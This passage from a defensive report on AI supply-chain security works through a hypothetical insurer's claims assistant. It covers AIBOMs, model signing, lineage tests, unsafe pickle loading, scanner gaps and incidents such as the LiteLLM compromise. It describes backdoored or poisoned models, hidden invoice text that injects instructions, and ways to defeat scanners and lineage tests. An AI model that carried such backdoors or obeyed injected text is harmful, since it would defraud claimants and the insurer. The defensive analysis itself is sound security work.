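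Suppose, though, that researchers find poisoned pages in a web dataset that several developers have used. The dataset's name isn't in the table, but Larkmoor has withheld the names of its sources, so the insurer can't tell whether the problem affects it. It would be a mistake to conclude that it doesn't, as the insurer could under CISA's standard for an SBOM. Software that searches AIBOMs should therefore be able to report that the answer is unknown, since a program that reports only matches would lead the insurer to think it was unaffected.

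Most of the verified entries concern things the insurer made or packages it could inspect anyway. The unknown entries mainly concern Larkmoor's training data and the embedding model, the same parts where the analyst still had to make assumptions after using STRIDE and the catalogues. The AIBOM therefore gives the insurer a short list of questions for Larkmoor, the embedding provider and the labelling contractor. It also lets the insurer attach each assumption in its threat model to a specific entry, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has poisoned the model.

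The insurer also cannot expect software to fill in the gaps, because a tool like the one Erfan and colleagues used can only collect what uploaders have written.

Keeping the list up to date is more work than for ordinary software. CISA expects a new SBOM with each new version or update. The insurer's document index changes whenever a claimant uploads an invoice, so its hash is soon out of date, and the embedding provider may replace its model without announcing a release. CISA recognises a similar problem with cloud software, where a stream of new SBOMs could overwhelm producer and customer, and mentions snapshots as one way to cope. For the index, the insurer would probably do better to record who can add documents and keep a nightly snapshot than to issue a new AIBOM for each invoice.

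### Behaviour that a list can't record

People who favour AIBOMs admit that even a complete and current list would leave out a lot. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM can show what a system was built from but can't fully capture what it is doing at a particular moment. For example, the hidden text in the dishonest claimant's invoice passes through the index, the model and the payment tool, which are all on the insurer's list, without changing any of the models or software. The G7 group also says that an AIBOM isn't sufficient by itself and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

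Agents widen the gap. A system may start an agent for one task, give it some of a user's authority, let it call outside tools and then shut it down. Friedman and Leiserson single out the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, as making it harder to tell where a system ends. Suppose the insurer let its assistant choose among price-checking tools that garages offer through this protocol. An AIBOM made in the morning might not include a tool the assistant used that afternoon. The insurer could approve a fixed set of tools in advance and log every call, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

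The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for how much a system can decide by itself, which it thought could help people judge the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety rules. This omission is a loss for threat modellers. Knowing that a handler must approve every payment helps an analyst estimate the likely damage from a backdoor more than knowing the model's architecture does, and a bill of materials could record it in one line.

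OWASP plans to put some of this into the next version of its format. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, it is due in autumn 2026, and OWASP expects the standards body Ecma International to approve it in December. Users will be able to record trust boundaries and whole threat models, including those made with STRIDE or MAESTRO, and exchange them as they now exchange SBOMs. They will also be able to record what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where a person must approve its actions, and what it has done.

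With such files, the insurer could link each threat to the component it concerns and review the threat whenever that component changed. A record of past behaviour is weaker evidence about the next run, especially if a backdoor's trigger hasn't yet appeared. OWASP also suggests that an agent could record its own behaviour for a test suite or an independent assessor to verify. That check would be essential, because an attacker who controlled the agent could also control the record.

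## The case for proof of origin through signatures, attestations and weight comparison

The insurer also needs a way to check its AIBOM, where the entries marked "T" for the downloaded model rest only on Larkmoor's word.

People who want proof of origin think a list that anyone can edit is of little use until somebody can check its claims. A false entry can do more harm than a blank one, which would at least prompt someone to ask where the model came from. Suppose Larkmoor states on its card that it trained Larkmoor-8B-Base from scratch, when it had relabelled another company's model. If researchers then announced a backdoor in that other model, the insurer would search its AIBOM, find no mention of it and carry on.

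Relabelling does happen. In June 2024, as *modelDNA* recounts, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V had copied much of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Honest suppliers also have a reason to want checks, because a dishonest supplier can write a model card just as long as theirs.

### Hashes and signatures

The hashes in an AIBOM usually come from SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a match is very good evidence that two files are identical.

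But comparing hashes with the hub wouldn't reveal an attacker who had taken over Larkmoor's account and replaced the file, because the hub would display the new file's hash.

A digital signature deals with this. Larkmoor creates two mathematically related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. Larkmoor has to keep its private key safe, and the insurer has to be sure the public key is really Larkmoor's.

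### Signing and verifying a model

Model developers need a common way to do this, because a model is usually a folder of files and some are enormous. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group. Larkmoor would use it like this:

1. Software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads.
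2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. Larkmoor signs the manifest and publishes the signature as a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

One signature covers the whole folder because the files depend on each other. An attacker could change the model's behaviour by swapping the tokenizer without altering the weights.

Larkmoor can sign with its own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, an employee or an automated program logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account, so nobody has to guard a key for years. Sigstore also records the signing event in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch this log for their own identity. If a thief used Larkmoor's account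 to sign a backdoored model, the log would contain the evidence, but this would help the insurer only if somebody at Larkmoor was checking the log.

To verify the model, the insurer gives the software the model folder, the signature file, the signer's expected identity and the login provider that vouches for it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature and certificate, and confirms that the signing event is in the log. The insurer should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, because an intruder could have altered the stored copy since the last check.

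A lookalike account can sign its own files, and the check will pass if the insurer copied the expected identity from the lookalike's page. It would be safer to take the identity from a contract or from Larkmoor's own website.

A valid signature shows that these are the bytes Larkmoor released, provided nobody else controlled its signing identity. It doesn't show that the training data were clean or that the model behaves safely. If a poisoned web page had entered the training data, Larkmoor would have signed the resulting weights in good faith. The signature also doesn't show that Larkmoor trained the model, because anyone can sign a copy of someone else's weights.

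Promoters of signing sometimes overstate what it proves. Maruseac and colleagues write that their format lets organisations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of models, but a matching hash doesn't show that a model is trustworthy. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but this is true only of changes made after signing.

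### How many models developers sign

Two studies counted signed commits on Hugging Face before the new format existed. A commit is a saved change to a model's folder, and uploaders can sign each one. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits from 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, roughly one in every 6,800 commits. The site didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, and a deployer couldn't have independently checked the valid ones.

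The same study shows that requiring signatures can increase signing. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires them, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 were signed. On Docker Hub, where signing was optional, the signing rate was 1.0%. Only 72.9% of the Maven Central signatures were valid, however, mostly because the public keys were expired, missing or faulty.

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models since OpenSSF released its signing format. NVIDIA says it now signs each version of the models in its catalogue. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically when developers upload them. Automatic signing will probably get more models signed than appeals to uploaders, most of whom don't include a licence file. But a signature made at upload can't reveal anything that happened to the file earlier.

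### Attestations, and training as a "build"

A user can know who released a file without knowing how it was made. An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about how a component was made or checked. In in-toto, a widely used open format, each statement contains the component's name and hash, the type of statement, and the claims. An OMS manifest is an in-toto statement, as hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, explains.

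PyPI displays a good example of an attestation for an ordinary package, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*. The attestation gives the package's hash, the code repository and commit it came from, and the automated workflow that built it on GitHub's machines. A suspicious user can open that commit and read the source code.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for deciding how far to trust a record of how software was built. At its first build level, the supplier provides a record of how it made the package. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the people who run the builds, so a dishonest programmer can't forge the record.

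The insurer could attest to its own fine-tuning in this way. The statement would list the hashes of claims-model 1.3, the downloaded model and the labelled claims, along with the training program's version and the server that ran it. If somebody later swapped in a model trained on other labels, its hash wouldn't match the one in the statement. But the attestation wouldn't reveal labels that the contractor's employee had falsified before the run, because it would accurately record training on those labels.

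Pre-training is harder to fit into the scheme. The terabytes of text that serve as a model's source are too much for anyone to read, unlike a program's source code. Pre-training may also last for weeks, and in that time engineers restart the run after hardware faults and change its settings. The record has to include every restart and change to describe the run accurately.

Larkmoor could keep its datasets secret and still publish their hashes. If researchers later identified a poisoned dataset, anyone could hash it and look for a match. A match would suggest that Larkmoor had used the dataset, but the lack of one wouldn't rule it out, because removing a single duplicate changes the hash. An auditor could also use the hashes to confirm that the data Larkmoor produced for inspection were the data it had recorded earlier. The OMS format has an optional space for extra facts, but Maruseac and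 colleagues listed training-data sources and hardware as future plans.

The value of a signed record also depends on who runs the build. GitHub has no particular stake in what Cisco's package contains, but a large AI developer usually trains with its own software on machines it owns or rents, so it may be signing a record that is supposed to check the developer itself.

### Inferring lineage from the weights

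When no trustworthy record exists, a model's weights can be evidence of its origin. Two training runs that start from different random weights end with very different weights, even if they use the same data, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. *modelDNA* compared samples of weights from Mistral-7B with samples from a compressed copy of it and from an unrelated model of the same shape. On a scale where identical weights score 1 and unrelated ones about 0, the copy scored 0.998 and the unrelated model 0.003.

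Other measures are harder to interpret without a baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. People argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores for unrelated models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit in 2026 so that anyone could make such comparisons. The kit first compares the two models' configurations, such as the number and size of their layers. If these don't settle the matter, it takes five measurements from the weights:

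- how the vectors for selected words and word-pieces relate to one another;
- how the lengths of those vectors are distributed;
- the weights in the normalisation layers, which keep values in a steady range and change little in fine-tuning;
- the overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last;
- the similarity of the weights in matching layers.

It combines them into a weighted average. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4% on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, with a precision of 98.1% (the share of claimed relationships that were real) and a recall of 94.6% (the share of real relationships that the kit found). These figures imply three missed relationships and one false alarm, a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer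 model into a 4-layer one or rebuilding a model's vocabulary, but that doesn't obviously explain the false alarm.

The real error rate may be higher than 1.8%, because Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each measurement should count. Even at 1.8%, searching Cisco's database of roughly 150 base models for a match to an unrelated model would produce two or three false matches on average.

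The first stage also has a flaw. Under the kit's rules, a close enough match in architecture produces the verdict "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights, yet Cisco points out that a configuration file can't show whether one developer copied another's weights. Models trained separately by two teams from the same published design could therefore get this verdict. The kit did distinguish Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, but the insurer should still check the score for the weights.

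*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the comparison a firmer statistical basis. Each layer of a model contains many hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order, whereas a model trained from a different random start would match it only by chance. The test therefore measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them 999 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the original order gives a closer match than every shuffled version, the p-value is 1/1,000, so independent models would produce this result once in a thousand tries. The p-value is valid whatever data the models were trained on.

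Zhu and colleagues ran tests that compare weights on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word-pieces), over a third of Llama 2's original amount.

A copier could defeat these tests by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that lines up the units before comparing them. Its result was close to zero for every related pair tested, including some where they had retrained whole layers from scratch, and it behaved like a proper p-value on 141 unrelated pairs. The test also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to initialize Llama 3.2-3B.

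Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only the models' answers to test whether one model was derived from another. They send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of control models, and count how often the parent and each control produce the same next token as the suspect. They report a relationship only if the parent matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does. The choice of controls is critical. With only four random controls, precision fell below 10% on the more varied of their two collections of models.

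| Test | What it needs | Result | What defeats or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's kit | Both models' weights | 52 of 55 related pairs found; 1 false alarm in 56 unrelated pairs | Drastic shrinking; a rebuilt vocabulary |
| Zhu and colleagues' first tests | Both models' weights, with the same architecture | All 69 related pairs found | Shuffled units; a changed architecture |
| *modelDNA* | Samples of both models' weights | Right parent for all 13 derived models; no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs | Added layers; distillation |
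| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to about 3,000 prompts | Precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90% on over 600 models | Heavy retraining; deliberate disguise |

Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can also make weight comparison unreliable. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that aggressive pruning made some weight-based fingerprints fail, but that its own method, based on the model's attention patterns, still worked.

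Researchers disagree about whether a distilled model descends from its teacher. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent because it started from its own random weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses Cisco's definition, which counts formal distillation as descent. The broader definition suits a security team better, since the paper cites research in which specially made backdoors passed from teacher to student. However, comparing weights is a poor way to detect descent through distillation.

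Their paper also shows how weak the evidence can be for a single model. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen. Using Cisco's kit, they found that Qwen models made up an average of 20.9% of the nearest neighbours of the Qwen-based models, and 11.9% for the models NVIDIA trained from its own weights. But individual models in both groups ranged from 7% to 33%, so nobody could have used this figure to tell which group a particular model belonged to. Chang and colleagues rightly treat similarity as a reason to investigate.

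*modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights and takes only about two minutes. The insurer could use it to check whether Larkmoor-8B-Instruct resembles its stated parent, then look for undisclosed relatives. The insurer has no weights to examine for the embedding service, and Nikolić and colleagues' test doesn't apply either, because the service returns vectors rather than words. Cursor's customers could have tried that test on Composer 2, but extensive further training weakens it, and the researchers had tried it only on models with up to 4 billion weights.

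### The reproducibility objection

The main objection to signed training records is that outsiders can't check them by rebuilding the model. With some software, anyone can compile the source code and get exactly the published file, so nobody has to trust the person who built it. Training doesn't normally give the same weights twice, because computers round the numbers they add, and the result then depends on the order of addition. If a machine keeps three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 101. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over many thousands of training steps.

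Even if the insurer retrained the model with Larkmoor's data, code and budget, it would get different weights and couldn't easily tell whether rounding or a backdoor explained the difference. It would have to rely on Larkmoor's signature, and so trust Larkmoor rather than the file.

A signature still helps, because without one the insurer also has to trust the hub's staff and assume that nobody has stolen the password to Larkmoor's account there. It also makes it hard for Larkmoor to deny later that it released the file.

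Developers can force the additions into a fixed order on identical machines, though this slows the computation somewhat. This is realistic for the insurer's own fine-tuning, which it could run twice to compare the results. For pre-training, a checker would still need the secret data and as much computing power as the developer used.

Proofs of training are meant to let an auditor check a training run without repeating all of it. In one approach, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and records the data used between checkpoints. The auditor reruns a few of these intervals and accepts small differences due to rounding. For a model with 8 billion weights, a checkpoint that includes the training software's working values takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them need about 100 terabytes, which a company that can afford pre-training can also afford.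 Rerunning 10 of the 1,000 intervals would take about 1% of the original computation, but if one interval were falsified, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including it. A developer could also hide false records within the differences the auditor accepts, and researchers have forged such records for small models.

Cryptographic proofs can show that a training run followed the stated steps, and they do so without revealing the data. They remain impractical for large language models because producing a proof takes far more computation than the training itself.

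Trusted hardware is closer to practical use. Some recent processors, including NVIDIA's data-centre chips, contain a secret key and can sign a statement about the software running on them. A training program protected in this way could sign the hashes of its data and of the finished weights. The developer has to use supported chips and accept slower training, because traffic between the chips is encrypted. Anyone relying on the signatures has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, and a developer under examination has the same access if it owns the machines.

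## The case for treating every component as untrusted

Suppose Larkmoor trained its model on such hardware and could prove to the insurer exactly which data and settings it had used. Like a signature, this proof wouldn't show that the data were clean. Some security engineers conclude that a deployer should assume any component may be harmful, wherever it came from, and limit the damage it could do.

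The insurer can limit what each component can do without anyone's cooperation, but it depends on Larkmoor for lineage and signatures. Limits can also stop attacks that no catalogue lists yet. A program with no route to the internet can't send claimants' details there, however it became malicious.

### Opening a model file

Opening a model file is the clearest example of the risk. Python's pickle format is popular with programmers because it can save almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out as it opens the file. Some of these instructions fetch a function by name and call it. A legitimate file uses them to rebuild the arrays that hold a model's weights, but a malicious file can use them to run commands on the computer. Those commands run before the model produces any output, so testing the output afterwards doesn't prevent the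 damage.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that loading a model file does not run code stored in it. Each file contains a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the arrays, followed by the raw numbers (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). The format does not protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, but pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports pickle files in 44.9% of the repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer models seem to use safer formats more often, though the second figure leaves out older models that people still download. The publishers of the recent pickle files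 include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Their files may be harmless, but the format isn't safe just because one of these companies published the file.

A model whose weights are in a safe format can still be unsafe if it comes with its own code. Developers of unusual designs often publish Python code for using the weights, and the user has to switch on a "trust remote code" setting to run it. The code then runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. They also read more than 600 discussions among developers, some of whom thought the setting only allowed the software to read a model's description.

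Hugging Face puts verified badges on some organisations' pages to confirm their identity, but a badge doesn't mean that anyone has audited the code. A user who relies on a badge would be especially exposed if an attacker took over the organisation's account.

### What scanners on model hubs do

Hugging Face scans every upload. One of its tools, PickleScan, checks the functions that a pickle file would fetch against lists of safe and dangerous ones. Other tools look for ordinary malware, leaked passwords and known threats in model files. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning at the other four hubs they studied. None of the five ran a model's custom code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

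A function's name is weak evidence of what a file will do with it, because harmless models sometimes need functions that attackers also use. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. Most of these files had no Hugging Face scan result, so the rate across the hub may differ. But staff who see false alarms this often will probably start ignoring them. Scanners also miss attacks when they unpack a file differently from the software that loads it.

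Qin and colleagues' scanner also examines how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their tests and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The results are excellent, but the researchers assembled the test files themselves, and future attackers can study the scanner before writing their own malicious files.

### The 2025 study of model loading

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the documentation of five machine-learning frameworks and five hubs, then looked for flaws in two features advertised as restoring a complete model securely. These were "safe mode" in Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for saving models made with the framework scikit-learn.

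Researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, and every one could let a malicious file run code when somebody loaded it. Both tools describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format that can't run anything. But the loading software turned those descriptions back into Python objects and functions, and its checks had gaps. In one case, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for an older file format and gave no warning.

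Google's security team declined to fix that flaw, saying it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers then fixed it themselves. Fixes for all six flaws are now available, but many users are slow to update, and versions of Keras from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers also uploaded a test file for each one, with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never got a final label because one scanner didn't finish. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so "Not checked" would have been an accurate label.

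The researchers then surveyed people about how comfortable they would feel loading a shared model. The results cover the 53 respondents who had loaded or shared models before.

| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | Respondents worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, full loading | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 |

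Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable with a hub that scans its models. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and direct contacts. Respondents' trust in safe mode was also partly justified, since it does block some attacks. But four of the eight who still worried about Keras with safe mode on were security specialists, and about nine in ten of the non-specialists did not count malicious code as a concern in that mode. The name "safe mode" may have contributed to their confidence.

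Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". This rule is sensible for pickle files and Keras, but it goes too far for safetensors, which the study didn't test and which stores much less than a complete model. The study better supports the conclusion that loading software has to check more when a file can describe more.

### The controls, in order

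The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give the main official statement of this view in their supply-chain guidance. They tell organisations to "treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted", even though they also recommend reputable suppliers, signatures and AIBOMs. Most of the controls below appear in the guidance, though in a different order and in less detail.

The insurer would first quarantine Larkmoor's model by downloading it to an isolated machine that holds no claims data. Staff would scan the files there, check the signature and read any Python code that came with the weights. They would convert any weights in pickle format to safetensors. Converting a pickle file means opening it, so they should use a machine they can wipe afterwards. They would then copy the approved files to an internal mirror, from which all the insurer's other systems would download.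 The claims servers would never contact the hub, so they couldn't download a file that someone had replaced there after the check.

Next, the insurer pins its versions, which means its software loads an exact version of each component rather than the latest. It should do this for the model, any custom code and all 140 Python packages. Siddiq and colleagues recommend pinning but found that developers confuse it with the setting that allows remote code. Pinning only keeps the code from changing, so it doesn't protect against code that was already malicious when it was pinned. It also keeps known flaws in place, so somebody has to keep reading security notices and approving updates. The insurer can't pin the embedding model unless its provider offers fixed versions.

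Before approving a version, the insurer tests it on past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The Australian guidance recommends repeating such tests and protecting the data they use, because tampered answers would invalidate the comparison. The tests should expose a damaged file or a bad round of fine-tuning, but probably not a backdoor, because the test claims are unlikely to contain its trigger.

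The model then runs in an isolated environment that holds its weights, its serving software and no other sensitive data. A separate program retrieves documents and passes text in and out. A compromised package in that environment can read the claims that pass through, but not the whole claims database or the payment credentials. A flaw in the operating system or the graphics drivers could still let an attacker escape the environment.

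Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. The assistant can draft a payment but not send one. The payment tool should take the payee's bank details from the insurer's records, never from the model's output. The retrieval program should fetch only general guidelines and documents about the current claim, so that hidden text in an invoice can't make it retrieve another claimant's details.

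This matters more as models get more tools. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents, warning of privilege escalation and gaps in accountability. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies recommend giving agents their own identities. If the assistant had its own identity, the insurer could tell the assistant's drafts from those a handler typed, and could cut off the assistant without locking out the handlers.

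Malicious code that has read a claim still has to send it somewhere. To prevent this, the insurer can block all outgoing traffic from the model's environment except replies to the retrieval program, and allow only that program to contact the embedding provider. The block should cover internet address lookups, because malware can hide stolen data in them. The Australian guidance recommends dividing networks into segments but doesn't spell out limits on outgoing traffic. It should include these limits, because they are fairly cheap and work even when nobody has noticed the attack.

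The Australian guidance suggests monitoring inputs and outputs for prompt injection, leaked information and odd results that might indicate a backdoor. The insurer could log every document the model processes and every recommendation it produces, then look for garages whose claims get unusually favourable results. A backdoor trigger that appears in only a few claims a year would be hard to spot this way.

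Finally, the insurer needs a way to return to an earlier version. It should store the last approved weights, packages and document index together, and practise restoring them. The embedding service makes this harder because vectors from different models aren't comparable. If the provider has retired the old model, the insurer must convert every document again with a new one. The keyword search planned for outages would keep the assistant running during the conversion. Restoring old weights doesn't recover money already paid, but the insurer could use the logs to identify which claims to reopen.

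### What the controls leave

| Threat to the claims assistant | Main controls | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file or package | Safetensors, isolation, blocked traffic | An attacker escapes through a flaw in the isolating software |
| A replaced file on the model hub | Internal mirror, pinned version | The approved version was already harmful |
| Altered vectors from the embedding service | Limits on which documents the program can retrieve | The model reads the wrong guideline |
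| Hidden text in an invoice | Bank details from the insurer's records, limit on the amount | The model recommends a bad claim within the limit |
| A backdoor or false labels | A handler's approval, monitoring | The model writes a convincing summary of a fraudulent claim |

The controls are strongest against code that does something a language model has no reason to do, such as opening a network connection, and weakest when the model does its ordinary job badly. For example, a summary that leaves out the one suspicious detail in a claim breaks no rule, so the firewall and the payment tool treat it the same as a good summary.

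Wrong refusals are even harder to contain. If the model recommends rejecting an honest claim, nothing goes to the payment tool, so none of the safeguards around payment apply. The claimant loses money and may never find out why. The insurer's handlers need to review refusals as carefully as payments.

It could also have investigators re-examine some claims without seeing the model's summary. If they chose 2% at random and a fraud ring filed 50 claims, the chance of choosing at least one of the ring's claims would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, though an investigator would still have to recognise the fraud. At a thousand claims a day, this would add 20 investigations daily.

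As another check, the Australian guidance suggests running several models on the same problem and comparing their answers, though it warns that this may be too expensive for lower-risk systems. The models should have different ancestors, because two models fine-tuned from Larkmoor-8B-Base could share a backdoor and give the same wrong answer. The insurer would therefore still need the lineage records.

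### The cost of confinement

Critics of confinement usually say that it makes systems less useful. PyTorch now opens pickle files by default with a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that this loader would reject. At least one library, Flair, turns the restriction off so that its models will load.

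More precise restrictions block fewer harmless models. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out from a library's source code which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Developers whose models fail to load look for workarounds. Siddiq and colleagues describe people copying repositories, editing model files by hand and patching libraries to avoid enabling remote code. A company that imposes very strict rules may end up with unofficial copies that nobody has checked.

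The insurer loses little by treating every component as untrusted, because its assistant reads documents and drafts payments and does not need to browse the web or install software. An agent that is useful because it can choose its own tools would lose much more.

The more serious objection is that confinement can't prevent harm done through actions the system has permission to take. Supporters reply that the deployer decides what those actions are. The insurer could cap the total the assistant drafts in a day and delay large payments, which would limit its losses from false drafts. This works for payments but not for advice, because no cap limits how misleading a summary can be. The insurer can reduce that risk only by relying less on the summaries, and so giving up some of the time it hoped to save.

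A deployer cannot distrust every component. The insurer has to trust its firewall, the software that isolates the model, the payment tool and the logs. It has good reason to trust the payment tool, because its own developers wrote it and can read every line. Because it has limited time to inspect the rest, it should also consider where each component came from. If it has to choose between a signed model from a developer it knows and an identical-looking one from an account created last week, it should choose the signed one and still run it without internet access.

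## Which attacks have happened, and would a threat model have named them?

Which precautions the insurer should adopt first depends on what attackers do. Engineers who extend ordinary threat modelling expect trouble in the code and credentials around a model, while supporters of methods made for AI worry more about the model and its training data. Most confirmed attacks on AI supply chains have come through ordinary code. But stolen passwords are much easier to notice than altered weights, so the public record probably overstates the share of attacks that come through ordinary code.

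### Malicious packages

PyTorch disclosed the torchtriton attack on 31 December 2022. The project kept its own package of that name on a separate index, for use with its nightly builds, which are test versions released every day. Someone uploaded a different package called torchtriton to PyPI. Python's installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. When a program imported it, the package read environment variables (where programmers often keep passwords), login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out disguised as internet address lookups.

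PyTorch didn't import the package by default, so some people who installed it will have lost no data. The project didn't say how many people were affected. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

Later attackers took over genuine packages, which is more dangerous because people already use them. In December 2024 someone added a cryptocurrency miner to Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. PyPI removed four versions and traced the attack to the project's automated GitHub workflows and a compromised publishing token.

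The largest case involved LiteLLM, a package that lets one program call many companies' language models and so often has access to the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions that stole cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. A criminal group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy a few days earlier.

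Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to raise the alarm, after the malware disrupted his computer (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026). A bug had made the malware start new processes endlessly. Somebody would probably have noticed the theft even without the bug, though Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues otherwise. Later in the year, PyPI removed similar malicious releases within two hours, apparently without such a bug to reveal them.

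The number of people the attack harmed is hard to establish. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry, so its figures are more reliable. Even so, not every download means a victim, because many mirrors automatically copy every package on PyPI, as a contributor to the forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* points out.

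The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI counted, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. CloudSEK says its figures are a reconstruction of exposure and still need independent verification.

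A 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data is better evidence. The security company Hudson Rock linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce among them. The archive shows that data left somebody's computers, but finding a company's domain in it doesn't show that anyone later broke into that company.

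PyPI used the download figures to estimate how many people install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the period of the attack. The 119,000 malicious downloads were about 46% of that. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software and its dependencies, were unaffected because the image pinned its versions. The insurer's pinned serving stack would have been safe for the same reason.

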